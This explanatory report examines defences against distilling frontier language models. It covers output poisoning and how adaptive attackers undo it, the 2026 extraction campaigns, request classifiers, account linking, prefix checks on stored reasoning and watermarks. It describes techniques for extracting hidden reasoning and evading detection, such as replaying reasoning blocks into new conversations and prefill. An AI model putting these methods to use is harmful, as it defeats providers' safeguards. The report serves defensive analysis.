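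On MATH, the student's drop in accuracy also shrank, from about six points to two. The standard errors for the adaptive students were about one point, so the evidence that any protection remained is weak. The adaptive students scored above the 11.3% reached by a student trained only on questions and final answers, so the defended traces were slightly useful to a trainer who weighted them.

Allouah and colleagues regard these adaptive scores as a lower bound on what an attacker could recover, because their student didn't choose its prompts, repeat queries or rewrite anything. It also didn't use the filters described above. In the filtering experiment, which used slightly different settings, reweighting alone beat filtering by 15.7 points under ADS and 12.7 under PoE.

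### Sending more requests

An attacker that knows the correct answers can ask again wherever the teacher was wrong. Libon and colleagues found that this gained the attacker almost nothing when the query budget was fixed at an average of one request per prompt, because each repeated request left another prompt unsent. They then raised the budget in steps to four requests per prompt and deleted repeated text throughout.

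With two requests per prompt, the student nearly recovered at the three weakest of the five settings. Its accuracy almost matched that of a student whose teacher used ordinary temperature sampling. At the two stronger settings, recovery took more requests. The matched-utility budget, which allows the attacker as many tries as an honest customer needs, was enough for near-complete recovery there. (They estimated this result by interpolating between the budgets they had tested.)

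A stronger defence makes customers repeat more of their requests, so an attacker can also repeat more without standing out. Under ordinary temperature sampling, extra requests barely changed the student's accuracy, so they helped mainly by undoing the defence, as reweighting did.

At the strongest settings of ADS, sending more requests no longer helped the attacker. At one of these settings, only 67% of prompts had produced a correct answer after 16 attempts. The defence still worked against this attacker, but the model's answers would have been too poor for the provider to sell.

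The test should cover several budgets, because a larger budget doesn't always produce a better student. The recovery that Libon and colleagues measured depends on an answer key, which an attacker collecting essays or legal advice wouldn't have.

### Changing the interface profile

In their last experiment, Libon and colleagues let the attacker use prefill to start every answer with the same ordinary word. The student gained about five points at every query budget. At the higher budgets, it recovered almost completely wherever the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy.

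One word can have this effect because the ADS penalty changes the most likely token most easily where the teacher is undecided, since a small push is enough to reorder two nearly equal candidates. An answer can start in many ways, and strange words often appear at the start. After a sensible first word, the teacher is more certain about the words that follow. Libon and colleagues confirmed that the uncertainty fell throughout the trace and that ADS changed the most likely token at fewer positions.

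We can infer little about other defences from this result, because some, such as deleting sentences from finished traces, don't depend on the teacher's uncertainty. But it shows why the provider has to test the interface it actually offers. Sampling settings and earlier conversation turns could also make the teacher more certain, and Libon and colleagues expect any input that does so to weaken ADS. They didn't test these inputs, or interfaces that summarise the poisoned trace before returning it.

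A provider can run this stage by switching on the inputs available to real callers one at a time. For each input, it repeats the best attack from the earlier stages and records how far the student's score rises. If one input accounts for most of the recovery, removing it may be easier than strengthening the defence.

### Training the student further

The tests described so far end when distillation ends, but Javaheri and colleagues argue that a capable attacker would keep training the student. They therefore trained several small models with distillation alone, reinforcement learning alone, and both in sequence. The table gives average accuracy on the mathematics tests GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, which is about as hard as MATH500.

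| Student | Starting score | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

The combination did best for every model in the table, so an attacker that wants the strongest student has a reason to use both. The last two columns show that, for an attacker that would do reinforcement learning anyway, distillation adds about six or seven points for Llama and Gemma but only 0.5 to 1.3 for the Qwen models. In a test that uses a Qwen student and includes reinforcement learning, distillation therefore provides very little benefit for a defence to remove.

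Distillation can help even when it produces lower accuracy than reinforcement learning, because it widens the range of problems the student sometimes solves. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a student solves a problem 5% of the time, its pass@8 is 34%, so reinforcement learning often has a correct attempt to reward. At a 0.1% success rate, pass@8 falls to 0.8% and there is almost never a correct attempt to reward. Javaheri and colleagues found that distilled students had higher pass@k at large $k$ than students trained by reinforcement learning alone.

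They attribute the difference to the two training losses. Distillation penalises a student heavily for giving a low probability to something the teacher often writes, which spreads the student's probability over many approaches, including some it can't yet carry out. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on approaches that already succeed. A poisoned student may therefore do poorly on a single attempt but still have learned enough for later training to build on. Measuring pass@k straight after distillation would be an easy way to detect this early.

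Javaheri and colleagues then applied ADS at different strengths and measured students before and after reinforcement learning. They call the poisoning low, mild or high according to how much accuracy the teacher loses from its undefended score. Each "no distillation" row gives results for the model that was not trained on the teacher's traces.

| Student | Training data | Teacher's relative loss | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
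|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | No distillation | – | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Unpoisoned traces | 0% | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Low poisoning | 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Mild poisoning | 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | High poisoning | 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No distillation | – | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Unpoisoned traces | 0% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
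| Llama-3.2-3B | Low poisoning | 10% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mild poisoning | 30% | 14.0% | 21.4% |

The Qwen student recovered completely from low and mild poisoning after reinforcement learning. Mild poisoning had lowered its score by 7.3 points, but it ended slightly higher than the unpoisoned student. High poisoning did lasting damage, but only with a teacher that had lost most of its accuracy. An attacker would have discarded that teacher's traces, since reinforcement learning alone gave 40.3%.

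It is less clear that the poisoned traces kept their value. By the end, even unpoisoned traces added only 0.3 points to what reinforcement learning achieved alone, so the denominator of $R$ is close to zero. The results on Minerva alone are more informative. Unpoisoned traces raised the final score there from 36.9% to 39.4%, and students trained on traces with low and mild poisoning reached 39.3% and 39.2%. This suggests that the benefit survived, but the evidence is a gain of 2.5 points for one very small model.

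The Llama results show the opposite. Unpoisoned traces added 3.6 points to the final score, so the defence had a real benefit to remove. Both poisoned students ended below the student that used reinforcement learning alone, so $R$ is zero. Under low poisoning, the poisoned student's gap to the unpoisoned one grew from 1.4 points before reinforcement learning to 5.6 after it. A test that stopped at distillation would have understated the defence's effect on this student.

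Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the lasting loss may simply reflect a worse teacher. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't show whether ADS affects the student differently from other ways of weakening the teacher. Training a third student on traces from a teacher weakened equally by a higher temperature would test this. The milder ADS settings, which weakened the teacher less, had no visible effect on the Llama student even before reinforcement learning.

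The title of their paper, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, fits the Qwen result better than the Llama one. Reinforcement learning may change the verdict on a defence in either direction, so a provider should run it on at least one student that clearly benefits from distillation. The researchers also found that, after reinforcement learning, the reasoning summaries returned by current commercial interfaces can help an attacker about as much as the full traces.

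### Whether a defence holds across attacks and models

Three of these four papers use ADS as their main case, so their results don't show that DOGe, CALA or sentence deletion would fail in the same way. The October 2026 lifecycle benchmark by Liu and colleagues covers more defences, testing ADS, DOGe and trace rewriting against three attacks. It uses a 72-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, a Qwen2.5-7B student and 1,000 queries, most of them ordinary user requests. The accuracy below is an average over six tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

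| Attack | Student accuracy, undefended | Change under ADS | Change under DOGe | Change under rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on fixed prompts | 57.6% | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA | 57.7% | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

QEDKS is the attack that generates its own prompts, and SODA trains the student to prefer the teacher's answer to its own. No defence lowered the student's accuracy by more than about one point under all three attacks. ADS had a clear effect on the QEDKS student, which also sounded less like its teacher, but the SODA student scored slightly higher with ADS than without it. Trace rewriting was the most consistent defence but also one of the weakest. Its effect was much smaller than the drop to 8.6% that its designers reported on GSM8K.

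Liu and colleagues think the differences come from how each attack uses the answers. SODA, for example, turns them into comparisons, which may soften the effect of a flaw in any one answer. The differences may also come from how heavily each attack trains the student. According to the settings they list, fine-tuning on fixed prompts went through the 1,000 answers once, in at most about 31 updates. QEDKS went through its answers twice, in up to 125 updates and with a learning rate ten times as high. A student that barely trains on the answers can't lose much when they are poisoned, so part of the apparent robustness of fine-tuning on fixed prompts may be due to light training.

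The benchmark gives no score for the student before distillation, so nobody can calculate $R$ from it. It also runs each defence at only one strength. It tests adaptive attackers, who paraphrase or translate the answers before training, only against defences that mark text so it can be recognised later. It therefore shows whether ADS, DOGe and trace rewriting work across different attacks, but not whether they work against an attacker who adapts to them.

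The other experiments are narrower. The ADS students trained by Allouah, Libon, Javaheri and their colleagues have at most three billion parameters and learn mostly school and competition mathematics. A rival laboratory could clean the traces with a much stronger model than Libon and colleagues used, which might make adaptation more effective. But it can't easily query the model again or use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers it can't check, so adaptation could recover less on such tasks.

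Nobody has yet run the whole procedure on one defence. Libon and colleagues combined cleaning, repeated requests and prefill, Allouah and colleagues tested reweighting, and Javaheri and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on uncleaned traces. Cleaning the poisoned Llama traces before training might have closed the gap that remained after reinforcement learning.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

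Despite these results, a defence may be good enough if it makes distillation so slow, expensive or conspicuous that the attacker gives up or uses another source. This is a reasonable standard, and companies apply it to most kinds of security. Testing whether a defence meets it requires measuring how much work an adaptive attacker needs to reach a fixed score, but the experiments mostly compare students' scores after a fixed amount of work.

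A rough estimate from the results on repeated requests suggests that ADS, at its weaker settings, costs the provider far more than it costs the attacker. The attacker needed about 5,231 extra requests to recover, which would cost about 90 dollars at the GPT-5.4 mini price quoted earlier. Even doubling a campaign of ten million requests would add only about 173,000 dollars. But a provider that ran ADS for every customer would almost triple the generation time of all its traffic.

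To support the reply, a provider would have to choose a target score for the student and measure, with and without the defence:

- how many requests and distinct prompts the best adaptive attacker needs to reach that score
- how much computing and staff time the attacker spends on cleaning, reweighting and further training beyond what it would do anyway
- what the same score would cost from the attacker's next-best source, such as an open model's traces or reinforcement learning alone
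- how many extra requests honest customers make, and how many customers leave

A defence can lower a student's performance only to the level the attacker could reach with the next-best source of training. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, reinforcement learning alone came within 1.3 points of the best result with distillation, so an attacker with that student would lose very little by doing without the teacher. For Llama-3.2-3B, the difference was six points, so a defence could have a larger effect.

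Having to send extra requests probably deters an attacker more by raising the risk of detection than by adding expense. An attack that needs twice as many requests has to use more accounts or send more from each one, and both give the provider more to notice. The argument for defences that force extra requests is therefore strongest when the provider also monitors requests, and a test of such a defence should record how much sooner monitoring finds an attacker who needs them.

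Javaheri and colleagues also turn to monitoring, but for a different reason. They argue that changing individual responses is unlikely to stop distillation, because a researcher who asks for a proof needs the same steps as an attacker who wants to train on it. They instead propose batch-level defences, which examine related requests together. Such a defence could also catch an attacker who uses the teacher only to grade the student's answers. They judge that existing versions mostly detect a campaign after it has happened, and that detecting one in real time is hard when the requests come from many accounts in different places.

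## Using what the provider can see: requests and accounts

The effect of poisoning depends on a student the provider can't observe, but the provider can see its own traffic. If it recognises a distillation campaign, it can refuse the requests or close the accounts. This cuts off the student's data, whatever the student's architecture. If the provider only suspects a caller, it can alter that caller's answers and leave everyone else's alone.

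### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers | request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer vision | metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
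| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use | metadata, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also reach, so volume alone would have exposed few of them. But the spread was wide, and Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, for an average of more than 3,400 exchanges each. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

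Google said a single campaign sent Gemini over 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged in a White House memo quoted by ASIS International that Chinese campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accuse the six of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. The advisory dates DeepSeek's collection for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out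 in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

On 30 September, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The callers moved protected reasoning from one conversation to another and had the model write it out there, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw low-level activity from 1 July, then 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on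 behalf of Moonshot, but Johnson notes that it published no technical evidence for this and declined to share more "for security reasons".

The accused companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Johnson had asked Moonshot for comment but had no reply to report. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China's government responded to the broader dispute by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. Nearly all the public evidence about these campaigns therefore comes from the accusing companies and the US government, and outsiders can't check the logs.

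### Classifying single requests

A request classifier is a model that reads a request, and sometimes the answer, and estimates the probability that the caller is trying to extract training data. The provider chooses a threshold and acts on every request that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more extraction but also stops more honest customers.

Attempts to obtain hidden reasoning are the easiest for a classifier to detect, because it can look for the attempt in the request itself, without predicting how the caller will use an ordinary answer. But Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that people also use each of the common extraction methods for harmless reasons. For example, a programmer who asks a model to explain step by step how it arrived at a faulty program may send much the same text as a distiller.

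Anthropic's current classifier has two stages, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In such designs, a first stage that uses little compute usually checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a slower, more accurate second stage. If the first stage flags 2% of honest requests and the second clears 95% of those, 0.1% of honest requests are blocked. 许 reports that Anthropic's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, and that the classifier has stopped several new kinds of attempt to extract earlier reasoning in another form.

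OpenAI also uses classifiers to scan the text a model passes to outside tools, where reasoning could otherwise leak, according to O’Shei (2026), *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes combining such safeguards with training of the model itself, detection of campaigns and enforcement. O’Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written summary that lists six attacking models in the test.

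These are large improvements against the attacks OpenAI tried. But a 0.2% success rate is one success in 500 tries on average, so a caller who can retry many times will extract some reasoning, and one who invents a new method may succeed more often.

### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags if distillation is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are distillation, $d$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of honest requests that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged request really is distillation is

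$$P = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a classifier screens a million requests, catching 90% of distillation requests and wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest ones. If 1% of the requests are distillation, it catches 9,000 of the 10,000 and also flags 990 of the 990,000 honest requests, so about nine flags in ten are right. If only 0.01% are distillation, it catches 90 of the 100 and still flags about 1,000 honest requests, so about one flag in twelve is right.

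| Share of distillation | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

The number of honest requests flagged barely changes from row to row, but the provider can conclude much more from a flag in some rows than in others. At 90%, it might reasonably suspend an account before investigating. At 8%, it could justify a mild response such as withholding one answer, but not closing the account.

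If a provider publishes a false-positive rate without the share of distillation in its traffic, customers can't tell how likely a flagged account is to be distilling the model. The share also differs between groups of customers. It may be high among new accounts that arrive through a reseller and close to zero among hospitals, so the same flag deserves different treatment in the two groups.

False alarms also accumulate on busy accounts. If alarms are independent and each request has a 0.1% chance of a false one, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests a day has a 63% chance of triggering at least one that day. Requiring five alarms in a day instead of one cuts that chance to about 0.4%.

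Independence is doubtful, though, because a customer whose normal work resembles distillation will set off the classifier repeatedly. CNAS (2026) gives examples of legitimate distillation. Black Forest Labs distilled its own image model into smaller versions, the Allen Institute for AI used distillation techniques to develop Olmo 3, and OpenAI offers tools that let business customers train custom versions of its models. Companies that collect a model's answers to thousands of similar test questions to decide whether to buy it would also risk being flagged.

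### Linking accounts

Combining evidence from many requests and accounts helps with rare attacks. Write the suspicion about an account as odds, and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each signal, which is how much more common that signal is among distillers than among honest customers:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_n$$

Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a campaign. A new account immediately runs at its maximum usage, which is 10 times as common among distillers. It shares a payment method with many other accounts ($r = 50$), and its prompts follow a template that appears across hundreds of accounts ($r = 20$). Separately, these signals raise the probability to only about 1%, 5% and 2%. Together they multiply the odds by 10,000 and raise it to 91%. (The ratios are invented.)

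The signals used in practice are similar. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching how much an account uses relative to what it pays, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and subscriptions that carry a whole enterprise's traffic. Anthropic found that the accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns.

Multiplying the ratios is only correct if the signals are independent among honest customers. They may not be in a university course, where two hundred students might open accounts on the same day, on one network and one payment card, and send variations of the same assignment. All three signals then have the same innocent cause, so multiplying the ratios greatly overstates how suspicious the accounts are.

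Linking accounts matters most when each account does very little. The 4,000 users in OpenAI's July data sent four matching prompts each on average. A rule that required five flags from one account would have missed most of these users, while a search for the same pattern across accounts had 16,000 examples to use.

Providers can extend the same search beyond their own systems. A campaign that splits its requests evenly among four companies looks a quarter as large to each. The three agencies therefore recommend comparing data across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud companies. Johnson reports that OpenAI told the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, about the July campaign because other companies' models had the same weakness.

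### Identity checks, usage limits and charges

If an attacker gets $n$ requests from each account before the provider closes it, a campaign of $Q$ requests takes $Q/n$ accounts. For 16 million requests at 670 per account, that is about 24,000 accounts. If the provider closed accounts after 100 requests, the same campaign would take 160,000.

Identity checks raise the price of each account. At the GPT-5.4 mini rate quoted earlier, 16 million requests would cost about 277,000 dollars. If each fraudulent account costs five dollars to set up, a figure invented for this example, 24,000 accounts would add 120,000 dollars and 160,000 accounts would add 800,000 dollars. Earlier detection and stricter checks can therefore make accounts the largest expense, though a well-funded laboratory could still pay it.

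Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to open fraudulent accounts. These routes also help people without much money or an established company behind them, so they are the first to be inconvenienced. Johnson reports that OpenAI improved its sign-up controls after the July campaign and expanded its network monitoring.

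Closing accounts has been a large part of the response. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. DoNews reports that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands a week.

Usage limits and charges make retries harder to sustain. Accounts that repeatedly try to extract Claude's reasoning get stricter limits. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, if the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If each extraction attempt has a 0.2% chance of success and a blocked request costs two cents, one success costs about ten dollars on average. Previously, the 499 failed attempts would have been free. The charge also applies to honest customers whose requests the classifier blocks by mistake.

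### Restricting access to stored reasoning

A model working through a long task needs its earlier reasoning at later steps, so some interfaces let callers send back the encrypted or signed blocks that contain it. The July campaign exploited this, since a caller can take a block that works in any conversation and send it in one designed to expose its contents.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Preserved thinking* describes two checks on each returned block. The first is whether the current model may read blocks from the model that wrote this one. If it may not, the interface silently drops the block. The second is whether anything before the block has changed, including the system prompt, the list of tools and all earlier messages. If so, the block and all later blocks become invalid, and the interface either drops them or rejects the request. 许 adds that only the organisation that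 made the original request can use the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

To build such a check, a provider usually computes a short code from the prefix with a secret key and stores it in the block. When a caller sends the block back, the provider recomputes the code from the new prefix and compares the two. If the caller has changed even one character of the prefix, the codes won't match, and the caller can't forge the right one without the key. O'Shei describes a similar rule at OpenAI, where editing an earlier message makes the interface drop the reasoning that followed it.

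Unlike a classifier, the prefix check doesn't need to infer a caller's intent, so its reliability doesn't depend on the share of distillers in the traffic. But it does break some legitimate software. If a scheduling assistant puts today's date in its system prompt, a conversation that continues after midnight has a new prefix, and the assistant loses its earlier reasoning or gets an error. The same can happen to software that adds a tool partway through a conversation, shortens old results to save space, or removes a reminder that is no longer needed.

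Anthropic enforces the prefix check by default only for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, which spares existing customers from a sudden change. But a developer testing with an older account won't see the errors that customers get when they run the same software through newer accounts. Anthropic advises every developer to write software that only adds to a conversation, and offers a setting that flags blocks that would fail the check. Customers who use Anthropic's own applications don't need to change anything.

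O'Shei objects to the general trend toward hiding reasoning. He argues that users pay for the reasoning tokens and that the trace is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. If nobody can read it, a faulty process may run longer and do more damage before anyone stops it. The checks on returned blocks add little to this problem, since customers already couldn't read the blocks.

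### Altering answers only for suspected callers

A provider can restrict ADS, product-of-experts or a rewriter to flagged callers, as Ngo and Chattopadhyay do with style steering. This greatly reduces the added generation time and the loss of accuracy for honest callers. In the first row of the base-rate table, the classifier flags 9,990 requests in a million. Going by the GSM8K results of Allouah and colleagues, applying ADS only to those requests would raise total generation time by about 2%, compared with 193% if it were applied to every request. If ADS reached only 0.1% of honest requests, their average accuracy would fall by about 0.005 points instead of 5.1.

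That average is misleading if the provider flags accounts rather than individual requests. A few honest customers then get the degraded service on every request for as long as they remain flagged.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, so that the campaigns yield less. They also report that the Chinese companies check what they collect for tampering and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. A refusal is obvious, so the attacker resends the request by another route. An altered answer may stay in the training set, but only if it passes the attacker's checks.

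Undetected requests also limit how much altering answers can achieve. If the provider detects 90% of an attacker's requests, the other 10% still get unaltered answers. An attacker that doesn't filter the answers would train its student mostly on altered ones, and the student would probably learn less. An attacker that can tell the two apart could keep only the unaltered answers, which would number 1.6 million in a campaign of 16 million requests.

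For honest customers, a refusal is usually better than a silent alteration, because they know that something has gone wrong and can complain or use another model. If only one flag in twelve is correct, then for every distiller who gets a silently altered answer, eleven honest customers unknowingly get worse answers too. Silent alteration is easier to justify when several independent signals point to the same account. Even then, customers who learn of the practice may wonder whether every poor answer they receive was altered.

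Anthropic has used silent measures for a related purpose. In June 2026, the blogger Willison (2026) quoted its announcement of safeguards against using Claude Fable 5 to develop competing models. Anthropic weakens the model without telling the user, by changing the prompt, steering the model's activations or applying a small fine-tuned correction. It expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison believes this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions. In the same announcement, Anthropic said its measures against distillation attempts would remain visible to the user.

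### Measuring the effect of Anthropic's defences

The largest reported success of these methods is Anthropic's. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, cites "early evidence" that distillers are harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. The underlying measure is the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

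Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. A distiller who went unnoticed both before and after the change affects neither count, and one who switched to a new method that Anthropic hasn't spotted would look like one the defences had stopped. Campaigns also start and stop for other reasons. A company stops sending requests when it has finished training its model, and some distillers may have moved to another provider. 许 reports that Anthropic expects attackers to turn to less protected models if other companies don't follow. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects from the effect of the defences.

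Cutting the harvested data is unlikely to reduce the student's ability by the same proportion, because the first examples in a training set usually teach more than the last. One per cent of 16 million exchanges is 160,000, which is more than the whole campaign Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek and far more than the 5,231 or 10,000 examples in the academic experiments. Those experiments trained small models on narrow tasks, so a rival laboratory may well need more. The distiller also keeps the ordinary answers and summaries. Anthropic's comparison of students trained on full and summarised reasoning comes closer to measuring what a student loses, but it was a controlled experiment and did not test an actual distiller's model.

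Anthropic could use the harvesting figure to estimate protection by training its own students on samples of different sizes, such as everything a past campaign collected, a tenth of it and a hundredth of it, and comparing their scores. It has the logs, so it would not have to guess what the distillers received.

The downsides are easier to establish. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful revenue" by refusing distillers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. At an invented price of five dollars per million tokens, each trillion would bring in five million dollars. Anthropic also acknowledges that honest customers may have to update their software, occasionally be blocked by mistake and be charged for blocked requests. A provider that does nothing avoids all of this and keeps the distillers as paying customers, an incentive that Anthropic itself points to, according to 许.

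### Traffic that detectors miss

Distillers rarely send all their requests from accounts in their own names. Anthropic describes resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts on its own interface and several cloud platforms, and replace each account that Anthropic closes. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. This mixing weakens every signal the provider could use to detect distillation. If a tenth of an account's requests are distillation, the account's subjects look varied and its timing looks irregular. The provider must also decide how to treat the other nine tenths, which may come from people who only wanted a cheaper subscription.

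The three agencies report that some aggregators automatically obscure the data that would identify a user. A provider that sees only the aggregator's address and payment details can't link the accounts behind it, so it has to rely on the aggregator to link them.

Some distillation requests are also normal work, so the provider cannot distinguish them from other customers' requests. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges concentrated on coding and tool use, which many paying customers also want from Claude. According to the agencies, MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. If a company stores the transcripts of such work and later trains on them, its requests need not differ from those of any other software company.

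The hardest case is data that the distiller never requested. Martindale calls the purchase of third parties' conversations an "elusive vector". The people who held those conversations may be honest customers with verified identities, ordinary habits and no connection to a campaign, so request classifiers and account links have nothing to detect. Selective poisoning doesn't help either, because the provider had no reason to alter the answers. Only measures that apply to everyone, such as withholding the full reasoning or poisoning all outputs, affect this data.

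IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* concludes that industry defences are necessary but insufficient, partly because detection needs credible enforcement behind it. A provider can close an account, but it has little power over a foreign company that opens another or buys the transcripts. A government would also need stronger proof to take enforcement action than a provider needs to suspend a customer. If the transcripts were bought, that proof would have to come from the seller, the buyer or the student model.

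## Recognising a student after it has been released

Once a company releases a suspected student, the provider can query the student like any other customer and look for traces of the teacher in its answers. This works however the company got the teacher's outputs, including from resold transcripts.

Such traces are hard to find without preparation. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which most methods for detecting whether a language model was trained on a given text did little better than chance. Models fail to reproduce much of their training text and sometimes produce sentences that were not in it. A provider gets much better evidence if it marks its outputs before anyone collects them.

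### A watermark made from token lists

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known text watermark for language models in 2023. It works in four steps:

1. The provider chooses a secret key.
2. Before each new token, a hash function combines the key with the last few tokens, for example two, and produces a "green list" that contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, often half. Every pair of preceding tokens has its own list, which looks random to anyone without the key.
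3. The software adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token and samples as usual.
4. To check a text, the provider recomputes the list at each position and counts the green tokens. Watermarked text contains more of them than chance would give.

In the earlier example of "So", "Next" and "Wait", with teacher probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, suppose only "Next" is green. With $\delta = 1$, the probabilities become 39.6%, 53.8% and 6.6%. After "9 × 12 =", where "108" has a probability of 99.9%, the same shift leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. The watermark therefore appears mostly where the teacher gives several words a substantial probability.

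A student trained on this text learns to prefer "Next" after that pair of tokens because it appears there unusually often. The student doesn't learn a preference for pairs missing from its training text, because the lists for different pairs are unrelated. For this reason, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found the ordinary detector too weak for a student's text. They prompt the suspected model with material similar to its likely training data and count only tokens that follow pairs common in the teacher's watermarked text. If the model's weights are public, they feed the teacher's text through the model and check which token it predicts at each position.

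When a student's weights were public, a watermark test detected it with only 5% of its training data watermarked, and the probability of chance producing such a result was below 1 in 100,000. Request logs make the test stronger. When 0.1% of the logged outputs checked were in the student's training data, that probability was about 1 in 600,000, and at 10% it was below $10^{-30}$. A provider that has already linked a campaign's accounts would know which outputs to check.

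Other watermarks leave the teacher's probabilities unchanged and alter only the random draw. In one design, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, then picks the candidate with the highest $R_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is its probability. If the three words get 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, the results are about 0.31, 0.70 and 0.0001, so the software picks "Next". Averaged over keys, it picks each word with its original probability. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a watermark of this type adds at most 0.3% to sampling time and passes into students.

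Anthropic uses a related method, SynthID-Text, to comply with European rules on marking AI-generated text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that the company applies the watermark worldwide and that code generally carries less of it, because code leaves the model fewer free choices. This limits its use against distillers, who often want code. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that output from several older models may not carry the watermark reliably if the caller changes the temperature, top_p or top_k.

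### How strong is the evidence?

Suppose half of all tokens are green by chance, and the provider finds 5,200 green tokens among 10,000 from the suspect. If $T$ is the number of tokens, $G$ the number of green ones and $\gamma$ the share expected by chance, the excess in standard deviations is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}} = \frac{5{,}200 - 5{,}000}{\sqrt{2{,}500}} = 4$$

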